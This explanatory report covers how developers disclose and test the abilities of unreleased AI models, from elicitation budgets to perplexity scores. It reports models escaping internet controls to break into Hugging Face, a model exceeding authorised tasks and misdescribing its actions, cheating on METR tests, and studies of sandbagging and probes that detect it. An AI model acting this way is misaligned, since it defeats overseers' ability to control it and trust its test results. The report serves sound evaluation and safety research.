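# Disclosing and Verifying the Capabilities of Trained but Unreleased AI Models

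## What a withheld model is and why its abilities are in question

A withheld AI model is one whose training has produced usable weights but which its developer has not released to the general public. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Every large language model is withheld for some time between the end of training and its launch, and some are never released. While a model is withheld, the public cannot try it and learns about it only from the developer, from testers and partners to whom the developer has given access, or from leaks.

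### From training to release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has documented the early history of one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in unusual detail. The account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety.

In pretraining, the first stage, software runs a vast amount of text past the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. For Mythos Preview, the text came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. A model fresh from pretraining can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. To make it a better one, the developer post-trains the same weights on examples of good answers and usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful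 attempts.

A training run produces several versions of a model. Anthropic saved "snapshots" of Mythos Preview at various points, and it also had a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. Most of the test results in the card come from the final snapshot with safeguards on, but some of the risk analysis rests on the helpful-only version, and some of the worrying behaviour comes from earlier snapshots. Readers therefore need to check which version a claim about "the model" describes.

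The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, for instance to write code or do AI research. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. It first held a 24-hour review to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems, and it had never before held such a review ahead of internal use. On 7 April it published the card and announced that a number of partner organisations had access. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the partner programme. Anthropic's staff therefore had the model for six weeks before the public announcement, which is not long by industry standards. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's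 Gemini each spend months inside the companies that built them before public release.

The last stage is general release, which Mythos Preview never reached. For most of the leading American developers, release means that customers can send requests to the developer's servers. The weights stay where they were. (Some developers do publish the weights themselves, and a model of that kind is beyond recall.)

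News of a model can come out before its developer announces it. Fortune reported in March that Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos, weeks before the company announced the model. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) says the report caused cybersecurity firms' shares to fall. Investors were responding to the model's expected abilities, though hardly any of them could have used it.

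### Four situations behind the word "unreleased"

The simplest kind of withheld model is one awaiting release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a danger level in its own safety policy, in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level. Once such a model is released, outsiders can compare the developer's claims with what the product does. The comparison is still imperfect, because OpenAI strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions before the public release, and a customer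 whose request is refused learns little about what the model is able to do.

Mythos Preview belongs to a different group, the models that only selected partners can use. Anthropic judged that the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws would help attackers if everyone had access, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access for defensive security work to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities, did not require it to restrict the model, according to a footnote in the system card.

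Giving partners access to a model produces evidence that keeping it purely internal does not. By June, the first partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, by Anthropic's count, and they could contradict the company if it exaggerated. But partners see only how the model performs on the work they were given access to do. A bank that scans its own code learns a lot about the model's ability to find flaws in banking software, but almost nothing about its abilities in other fields, such as biology.

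A developer can also release a model but restrict access to some of its abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic issued one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. The model is not withheld by the definition above, but the public cannot use all its abilities, so much of the same difficulty about unseen abilities applies.

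A shelved model is one whose launch the developer planned and then called off. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), relaying that report in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model went beyond the tasks testers had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on those points. The problem was the model's conduct more than its power. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it had improved in other respects, giving up less readily on hard tasks. OpenAI then moved on to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra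 for professional work*).

A developer that cancels a launch and describes the model as "shelved" may delete the weights, train them further into its next product, or keep using them in-house, and readers can't tell which from the announcement.

Developers also keep some models for internal use by choice. The motive can be harmless, as when researchers train a model to try out a method, or it can be commercial. AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that once a model speeds up AI research, its owner has good reason not to sell it to competitors, and pointed to a coding assistant that Google had trained on proprietary data and reserved for its engineers. A clearer example is in OpenAI's August 2026 post about a security incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "a highly capable, internal-only research model" comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's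 public models. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, published that July (OpenAI, 2026), had called what seems to be the same model "pre-release", which would have led readers to expect it to go on sale before long.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November 2026, contains the broadest claim so far about internal models. It cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who say that both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some insiders want to keep future frontier models internal permanently and give outside customers narrower products, while others want the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety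 requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and neither reply, as Mills reports it, disputes that the models exist or that they are stronger than the public ones. There is also some public evidence of them, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that an Anthropic mathematician presented after working with an unreleased version of Claude. But the sources are parties to the dispute they describe, and some of them plainly want the companies to change course. "Far more powerful" is a judgement that nobody outside the companies can quantify. It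 is also unclear which situation these models are in. A model that its developer is still trying to make safe is awaiting release. Without any change to its weights, it could become shelved if that effort fails, or internal by choice if the insiders who favour keeping such models inside prevail.

### Danger without release

In January 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an early and clear argument that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still in the company's possession. At the time, most company safety policies, and much of METR's own past work, centred on tests before public launch. That approach suits a car or a toy, where the main danger is to the person who buys it. METR described three ways an unreleased model could endanger the public.

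- Someone may steal the weights and put the model to harmful use.
- Employees may misuse the model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. This can happen in internal use and even during training.

Tests on the eve of a launch come too late for the second and third of these and do little about the first.

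The steps also differ in how far a developer can reverse them. If a company withdraws a model from sale, customers can no longer misuse it, and if staff stop using it, misuse by staff ends too. But as METR observed, the weights can be stolen once they exist, whether or not anyone is running the model, so the risk of theft begins with training and lasts as long as the file exists. AI Frontiers added that the newest internal models are the most worth stealing, because a rival that waits to steal the public version stays behind.

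None of this makes withholding pointless. It shuts out the malicious customer, who was Anthropic's main worry about Mythos Preview, and METR itself granted that tests before launch prevent many harms and that secrecy about a model gives its owner some protection against thieves. The protection is thin, though. Even with Mythos Preview confined to a short list of partners, at least one group got unauthorised access to it through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. (That was use of the model, which is a lesser thing than possession of its weights.)

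A real example of METR's third route soon followed. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests of their hacking ability got around the controls meant to cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the break-in mainly to its internal-only research model. It has since deactivated that model, according to Fortune (2026).

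METR concluded that developers should test models for dangerous abilities before wide internal use and be open about how they handle even their nonpublic models. Anthropic's 24-hour review in February 2026 was a step toward such testing, though a short one. Openness is harder to assess because a developer can disclose how it handles one model but not the next.

### Disclosure, verification and completeness

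A disclosure is a developer's own statement about its model, made either to the public or in confidence to a government. Verification is a check by someone else that the statement is true. Completeness causes most of the trouble. A disclosure is complete if it leaves nothing out, so it can be incomplete even when everything it lists is correct.

Suppose a developer announces that its model scores 60% on a test, and an outside laboratory with access to the model runs the test and gets the same score. The developer also has a second model that scores 85%, and has told no one about it. The announcement is true and the laboratory has made no mistake, but anyone who takes 60% as the measure of what this developer can do will badly underestimate it.

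More testing of the declared model would not have shown whether the developer's list was complete. A tester with access can check each item on the list, but evidence that nothing was left out must come from somewhere other than the declared models, such as records of how the company used its chips, or employees willing to talk. The Mythos Preview card runs to more than 200 pages, and a reader who trusted every line would still not learn whether Anthropic had a better model.

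A complete list also requires a rule about which models belong on it. Taken literally, a duty to declare "every model" would cover each snapshot of each training run, including thousands of files of no interest. But a rule limited to models the company means to launch would have missed the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The threshold has to be somewhere between the two, and a developer that wanted to stay silent would have a reason to train or label its models to fall just below it.

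A withheld model raises three questions. The first is what anyone can know about it. The developer has the weights but may not have found everything the model can do, and outsiders start with much less. The second is what the owner can achieve by holding the model in reserve, and in particular whether the owner can deter a rival that has never seen it work. The third is how long the knowledge and the advantage last. A test result describes one version of a model, and further training can make it out of date. The advantage lasts only until a rival has a model of equal ability, an interval called the lead time. Just Security argued that restricting Mythos Preview "only buys time", given that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American frontier models within months.

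## How a developer finds out what its model can do

Developers must test a model on tasks to find out what it can do, because they cannot read its abilities directly from the weights, even with full access. The results depend heavily on how they run the tests.

### Why a score is normally a floor

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes the abilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. A test measures the abilities a model exhibits, while the assessor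 usually wants to know which ones it possesses. A model may possess an ability that it doesn't exhibit in the test because nobody has tried the right prompt.

Elicitation means closing that gap. Testers can reword the prompt or give the model tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code. They can put it in a scaffold, which is software that feeds the results of the model's actions back to it and lets it keep working for hours. They can allow more attempts or more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task.

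The token budget alone can make a large difference to test results. When AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raised the budget for software engineering tasks from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance rose by about 25%. Models completed some of its cybersecurity tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, so a tester who stopped at 1 million would have concluded that the models couldn't do those tasks. But MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens, and that a developer who cuts training computation tenfold needs roughly 25 times as much computation at the time of use to make up for it.

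Passing a test shows that a model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a model that fails might still succeed under different ones. For this reason, *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic papers that test AI models, treats a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation method as a claim about a test configuration.

Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability, because the answers may have been in its training data or it may have cheated. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so a model may do better on the benchmark than on the messier work it represents. The same paper points out that benchmarks mostly report average performance, whereas someone worried about danger needs to know how well the model can do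 at best, with a person stepping in to restart a crashed server or get it past a CAPTCHA. A benchmark score can therefore understate what a determined user could achieve.

### The steps of an assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how members of the forum, an association of AI developers, look for dangerous abilities in their models. If a developer fears its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, staff and outside specialists begin with a threat scenario, which sets out who the attacker is, what the attacker has to accomplish and where such attackers usually get stuck.

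The developer bases the test tasks on the scenario. If the specialists think that most novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, the developer can test whether the model helps novices complete laboratory protocols. The Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment, and its usefulness depends on how well the specialists have guessed the bottleneck. In a threat simulation, novices work through a simulated version of a long stretch of the scenario, some with the model and some without, and the developer measures how much more often those with the model succeed. This method doesn't depend on guessing the bottleneck, but it takes far more time and money.

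The approach that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the assessment can stop there. (During training, developers can also track how well a model predicts scientific text, an early sign of its grasp of the subject.) Comparison works for models behind the frontier, but it helps little with a developer's strongest model, the kind this report is mostly about, because the developer has no equally capable model that it has already judged safe enough.

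Elicitation comes next. METR (2024) published guidelines under which testers tune their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and take the score from another, so that they don't fit the method to particular questions. The guidelines aim to measure what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, because the threat may include people who fine-tune or otherwise modify it, as a thief who has the weights can. Few developers seem to argue carefully that their elicitation matches what attackers would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, scores developers on whether they have shown this. One policy that named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use got 50% because it gave no reason to think that they were enough.

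Then the testers score the attempts. A score of zero may mean that the model lacks the ability, refused the task or deliberately underperformed, or that a tool broke. Testers have to read the records of the attempts to tell these apart, then fix what they can and run the test again.

Finally, the developer compares the result with a threshold. Company policies tend to state thresholds in words, for instance that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy such a weapon. No benchmark measures that directly, so someone has to decide which score corresponds to it. A careful developer chooses a score well below the level it fears, to allow for abilities its testers have missed. A model that reaches that score gets stronger safeguards or a more demanding assessment.

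### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The model fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p and fails all of k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 5% and k = 50, the chance that all fifty attempts fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. A tester who tried once would most likely report that the model could not do a task that a user would most likely get done in fifty tries.

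The formula also shows that a run of failures rules out little. If p is one in a thousand, a tester who makes 50 attempts will see no success about 95% of the time, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. After 50 straight failures, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 6%.

All this assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often share a cause of failure. A model that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it the same way in all fifty attempts. A related mistake is to average success rates over tasks of unequal difficulty before applying the formula. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in one half of a test and no chance on the other half, fifty attempts at each task will solve about half of the tasks. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 5% would instead predict 92%.

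Someone also has to recognise a correct answer. A user who has fifty answers, one or two of them right, and no way to check them can only pick one at random, which is no better than making a single attempt. Code can be checked quickly by running it. Checking a laboratory procedure may take weeks of work for each candidate, so in practice k is limited to the number of candidates the user can check, however many the model can produce.

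### A mathematics test on two budgets

Mathematics is well suited to studying the effect of budget because software can check proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI and the University of Manchester, tested five models on 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours for each attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

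Epoch then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, mostly with a larger budget and changes to the set-up. Across all attempts, the model solved 5 of the 68 problems. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch does not call the 5 a benchmark score, because it tried some problems more often than others and under different conditions, but the same weights produced both results.

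Even the count of 2 depended on a correction for Astra's prices. OpenAI had not published them, so Epoch's software charged the model at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Every attempt could therefore spend more than Epoch intended. Astra disproved a third conjecture during the benchmark run, but the true cost was $405, so Epoch later excluded it. The correction is imperfect because the balance shown to the model during the run was wrong, and the model might have paced its work differently with the right one.

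The individual results show why a single success rate p misleads. Astra solved one problem in 6 of 6 attempts, another in 4 of 4, a third in 2 of 4, and two more in 1 of 3 each. It failed all 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems. In total, that is 14 successes in 192 attempts, or about 7%. At that rate, three attempts at each of the 61 problems should have solved about 12 of them, but Astra solved 5, two of them every time. The failures don't prove that Astra can't solve the other 56. A model that solves a problem half the time would still fail three attempts in a row one time in eight.

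The Lean requirement also hides some ability. A model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, which can take more work than the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model's 18-page proof about another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of code to formalise, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in one large release of proofs by OpenAI. That count covers every solver and every budget, so it doesn't measure Astra, but it shows how quickly a claim that no model has solved a problem can go out of date.

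Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test partly in response to the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes and not its failures. The complaint applies especially to withheld models. When a developer publishes a proof from a model that nobody else can run, outsiders can check the proof and learn that the model can produce such a proof at least once. They don't learn how many problems the developer tried, what it spent, or how much its mathematicians helped.

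### Three scores for one model

The scoring rule can matter even more than the budget. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's (2026) estimate depended on how such attempts were scored.

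| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

None of the three rules for scoring cheats is right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the work honestly, which nobody knows, while counting it as a success credits the model with software it never wrote. Discarding the cheats left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the ones needed to measure a long horizon. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

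It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art and that the model would not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That approach seems reasonable for a model that fits the trend, but it would give much weaker support for a similar conclusion about a withheld model that broke from the trend.

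### Models that hold back

The methods so far assume that the model is trying. A model is sandbagging when it performs below its real ability on a test, and either the model or its developer can be responsible. A model might recognise a test and underperform to avoid restrictions. Training meant to remove a dangerous ability might, if done badly, only hide it. A dishonest developer might also train a model to fool inspectors, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions.

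A model can hold back selectively on tests only if it can detect that it is being tested, and current models often can. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment and show "substantial situational awareness". Such awareness makes behaviour in a test weaker evidence of behaviour elsewhere, although it is not itself sandbagging.

To test whether elicitation can recover a hidden ability, researchers need models that they know have one. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made "password-locked" models, which did a task well when the prompt contained a password and performed like a much weaker model when it did not. Without using the password, the researchers then tried to recover the models' ability to program, do mathematics, answer multiple-choice questions and explain faults in code.

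Fine-tuning on good worked examples was very effective. For tasks with long written answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject often unlocked performance in others too. Where the researchers had no good examples but could tell right answers from wrong ones, they used reinforcement learning. This often worked, but it failed when the locked model hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward, as happened in mathematics with the weakest starting point.

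Fine-tuning on poor examples also recovered less of a model's capability. From this, Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that tests like Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on an earlier Claude's output, are weaker evidence than they appear. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a developer whose withheld model surpasses both its staff and its older models in some field has no source of good examples.

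In those experiments, testers tried to recover an ability that they knew was there. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied whether testers could tell that a model was hiding anything. One part of their team, which came from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The rest of the team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which were which.

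The testers classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging, largely because they relied on prompts and on reading the models' answers. Probes did better. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in the numbers a model computes while it works, and the probes identified the sandbagger that the testers missed. But some harmless behaviours also triggered the probes, and the testers did not trust them enough to act on the results. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which reviews later research, also notes that probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

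In a second phase of 80 hours, the testers could also train the models. They now caught the sandbagger they had missed, because one correct worked example sharply raised its scores. They mistakenly cleared the other sandbagger because they ran out of time to try this method on the only test where it was holding back. The researchers later found that one example would have raised its score on that test by 35 percentage points. The testers finished with two correct answers out of five, which is worse than guessing.

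Training on the tested task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also raised the scores of some harmless models, in one case by 10 points, so a jump in the score was poor evidence of concealment. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train a model on the relevant tasks before measuring a dangerous ability, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. If the training works, the developer gets a sounder measurement without needing to know why the earlier score was low.

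The exercise was limited to one team of testers, a handful of models, and tasks with definite right answers. Artificially locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that reasons about when to hold back. Such a model could also behave well in training and hold back elsewhere, but it might reveal this in its written reasoning, which the artificially locked models did not. Taylor and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of late 2025 could evade even basic monitoring unless someone trained them to.

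In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the difficulty to last. In this argument, a model that can tell apart all the inputs its examiner can is also able to answer as though it couldn't, and the examiner then can't distinguish it from a weaker model. A weaker model can't pass for a stronger one, because it has to answer in the same way any two inputs it can't tell apart, and an examiner who can tell them apart will notice. Behavioural tests can therefore set a lower bound on a model's ability, but they can set an upper bound only if the model cooperates.

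The result gives reason to doubt that asking the same model cleverer questions will eventually show what it can do. It covers perfect imitation, and Mahran leaves open whether a real model could work out the answers it would have to give. Fine-tuning may still help, because it changes the model's weights and may remove the concealment.

### Why the answer goes out of date

An assessment describes a model's weights together with the tools, prompts and budgets used at the time. Those can improve later even if the weights don't change. A better scaffold may let the model finish tasks it previously left incomplete, and if the cost of running the model halves, the same budget covers twice as many attempts.

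Sometimes a better prompt reveals a capability that a model already had. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* relays a report that two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, later proved one of the same results in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, the public models had been able to do it for some time, but nobody had prompted them properly. The evidence is thin, because the report is second-hand and knowing that a proof exists is a large hint, even if the models never saw Astra's.

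Withholding a model probably makes this problem worse. Customers try a released model on tasks that its developer never thought of, and some publish what they find. Only staff and selected partners test a withheld model, so some of its abilities may go unnoticed for longer, even by its developer.

### What a developer may claim after a failure

When a serious effort to elicit an ability has failed, the developer can truthfully state which version of the model it tested, with which tools, budget and further training, on which tasks, and how many attempts failed. If the developer says that the model cannot do something, it is predicting that nobody who might ever use the model will get it to do so, and it needs assumptions to infer that from its past tests.

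Some of these assumptions can fail simply because training works poorly. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats this as a bigger concern than models that resist training. A model may do a task better with a strategy humans don't use than by copying human examples, or it may need more examples than anyone has. In either case, fine-tuning would not bring out the model's full ability, even if the model wasn't hiding it.

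A developer can still strengthen its claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The most direct way is to give its testers a model with a known hidden ability, without telling them how to unlock it, and see whether they recover it. If they fail, their other negative results mean little. The developer can also report scores at several budgets. If performance has levelled off well below the threshold, more spending is unlikely to change the answer, but a score that was still rising when the money ran out supports almost no conclusion. Failure on an easier task is stronger evidence than failure on a hard one, provided that nobody could carry out the threat without being able to do the easier task. The tests should also cover a version of the model without safeguards, fine-tuned on the best available examples, since that is closest to what someone who stole the weights could build.

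Even then, the claim assumes that the model did not deliberately underperform, and Mahran argues that any safety case based only on behaviour has to state this assumption. Evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's written reasoning or monitoring of its everyday work inside the company. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that a later model with less observed misbehaviour might be more worrying, since it might only have learned to avoid detection.

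The claim also needs a defined scope. For example, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain serious risks. It later checked that nothing critical to those risks had changed in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's architecture, training incentives or means of acting, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, so the earlier judgement could stand. A developer can do the same for a withheld model by naming in advance the changes, such as a new scaffold or another round of training, after which it will test again.

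## Prediction error as a common measure of withheld models

A model's score on a task depends on the prompts, tools and budget that its testers choose. Developers also track a simpler measure, which is how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Measuring this requires no special prompting or scaffold, and a developer can do it as soon as pretraining ends. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, that all developers should report this measure and agree on limits based on it.

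With the essay, OpenAI published its own scores for the first time, covering models from GPT-3.5 onward. The scores measure log-perplexity, and lower scores mean better predictions. According to Hindustan Times, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. The chart also included an unreleased internal model that scored lower than GPT-6.2, which had launched five days earlier. The public could therefore compare a withheld model's score with those of its predecessors, but did not learn what the model could do.

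### How to calculate the score

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The tester looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero if the model was certain and right, and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The cross-entropy loss, L, is the average over all N tokens in the text:

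L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* defines perplexity as e^L, where L is cross-entropy loss, so log-perplexity equals cross-entropy loss.

Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 1.609, which average 0.80, and the perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.23. On average, the model was as uncertain as if there had been 2.23 equally likely tokens at each step.

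Pachocki's essay does not state the base of the logarithm, but machine-learning researchers normally use natural logarithms. On that assumption, the essay's scores convert as follows. The third column is e^−L, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What Pachocki links to the score |
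|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities, not yet known |

Small differences in loss per token add up over a text. If two models' losses differ by 0.15 per token, the better model assigns a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3 million (e^15) times as high.

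Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, which is equivalent to building a predictor. A compression program can give short codes to tokens to which a model assigns high probability and long codes to the rest. At best, it needs about L / ln 2 bits per token, where L is the model's loss in nats per token. For the same tokens, a fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 would make the compressed file 23% smaller.

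### Why scores from different tokenisers do not compare

Developers use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found that the amount of text in a token varies significantly between models and between kinds of text. A model with shorter tokens makes more predictions over the same file, and each is easier on average, so its loss per token can be lower even if it predicts the file less well.

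Dividing by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens removes this distortion:

bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Suppose that model A has a loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes, while model B has a loss of 0.76 per token and its tokens average 3.6 bytes. A needs 0.80 / (0.693 × 4.0), or 0.289 bits per byte, and B needs 0.76 / (0.693 × 3.6), or 0.305. B therefore predicts the text less well, even though its loss per token is lower. On a file of a million bytes, A makes 250,000 predictions with a total loss of 200,000, while B makes about 278,000 with a total loss of about 211,000.

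The same problem can arise within one company. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokeniser after GPT-4. According to *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, all of the company's models since GPT-4o have used a newer tokeniser with about 200,000 tokens. If the newer tokens hold 5% more code than the old ones, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so an uncorrected chart would hide some of the progress after GPT-4.

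### Do new abilities follow falling loss?

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities, and that later training and prompting mostly draw them out. On this view, GPT-4 could already use step-by-step reasoning well, which encouraged OpenAI to train for it and led to today's reasoning models. If pretraining creates the abilities, a measure of pretraining should track them. It should also remain useful longer than any one benchmark, since the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4.

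Pachocki's best evidence comes from mathematics. For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems as one way of evaluating them. When the company moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. Pachocki expects equally important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and warns that nobody may be testing for them.

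But OpenAI matched abilities to scores after seeing both. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the same point more sharply in response to the chart. The forecast for the next window is also a weak test of the theory, because almost any impressive new ability would satisfy it. A stronger test would be for OpenAI to name specific abilities, and the scores at which it expects them, before training the model.

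Two quantities that both improve over time will also correlate whether or not one causes the other. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but questions how much of the gain came from lower loss. He points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

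Pachocki lists as a weakness of the measure that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable but does not lower its perplexity. Two models with the same score can also differ greatly in capability if only one has had a year of reinforcement learning. The score could still be a guide to what a model might become after years of work, since GPT-4's pretraining arguably created much of the potential that later training brought out. But someone worried about a withheld model usually wants to know what it can do now.

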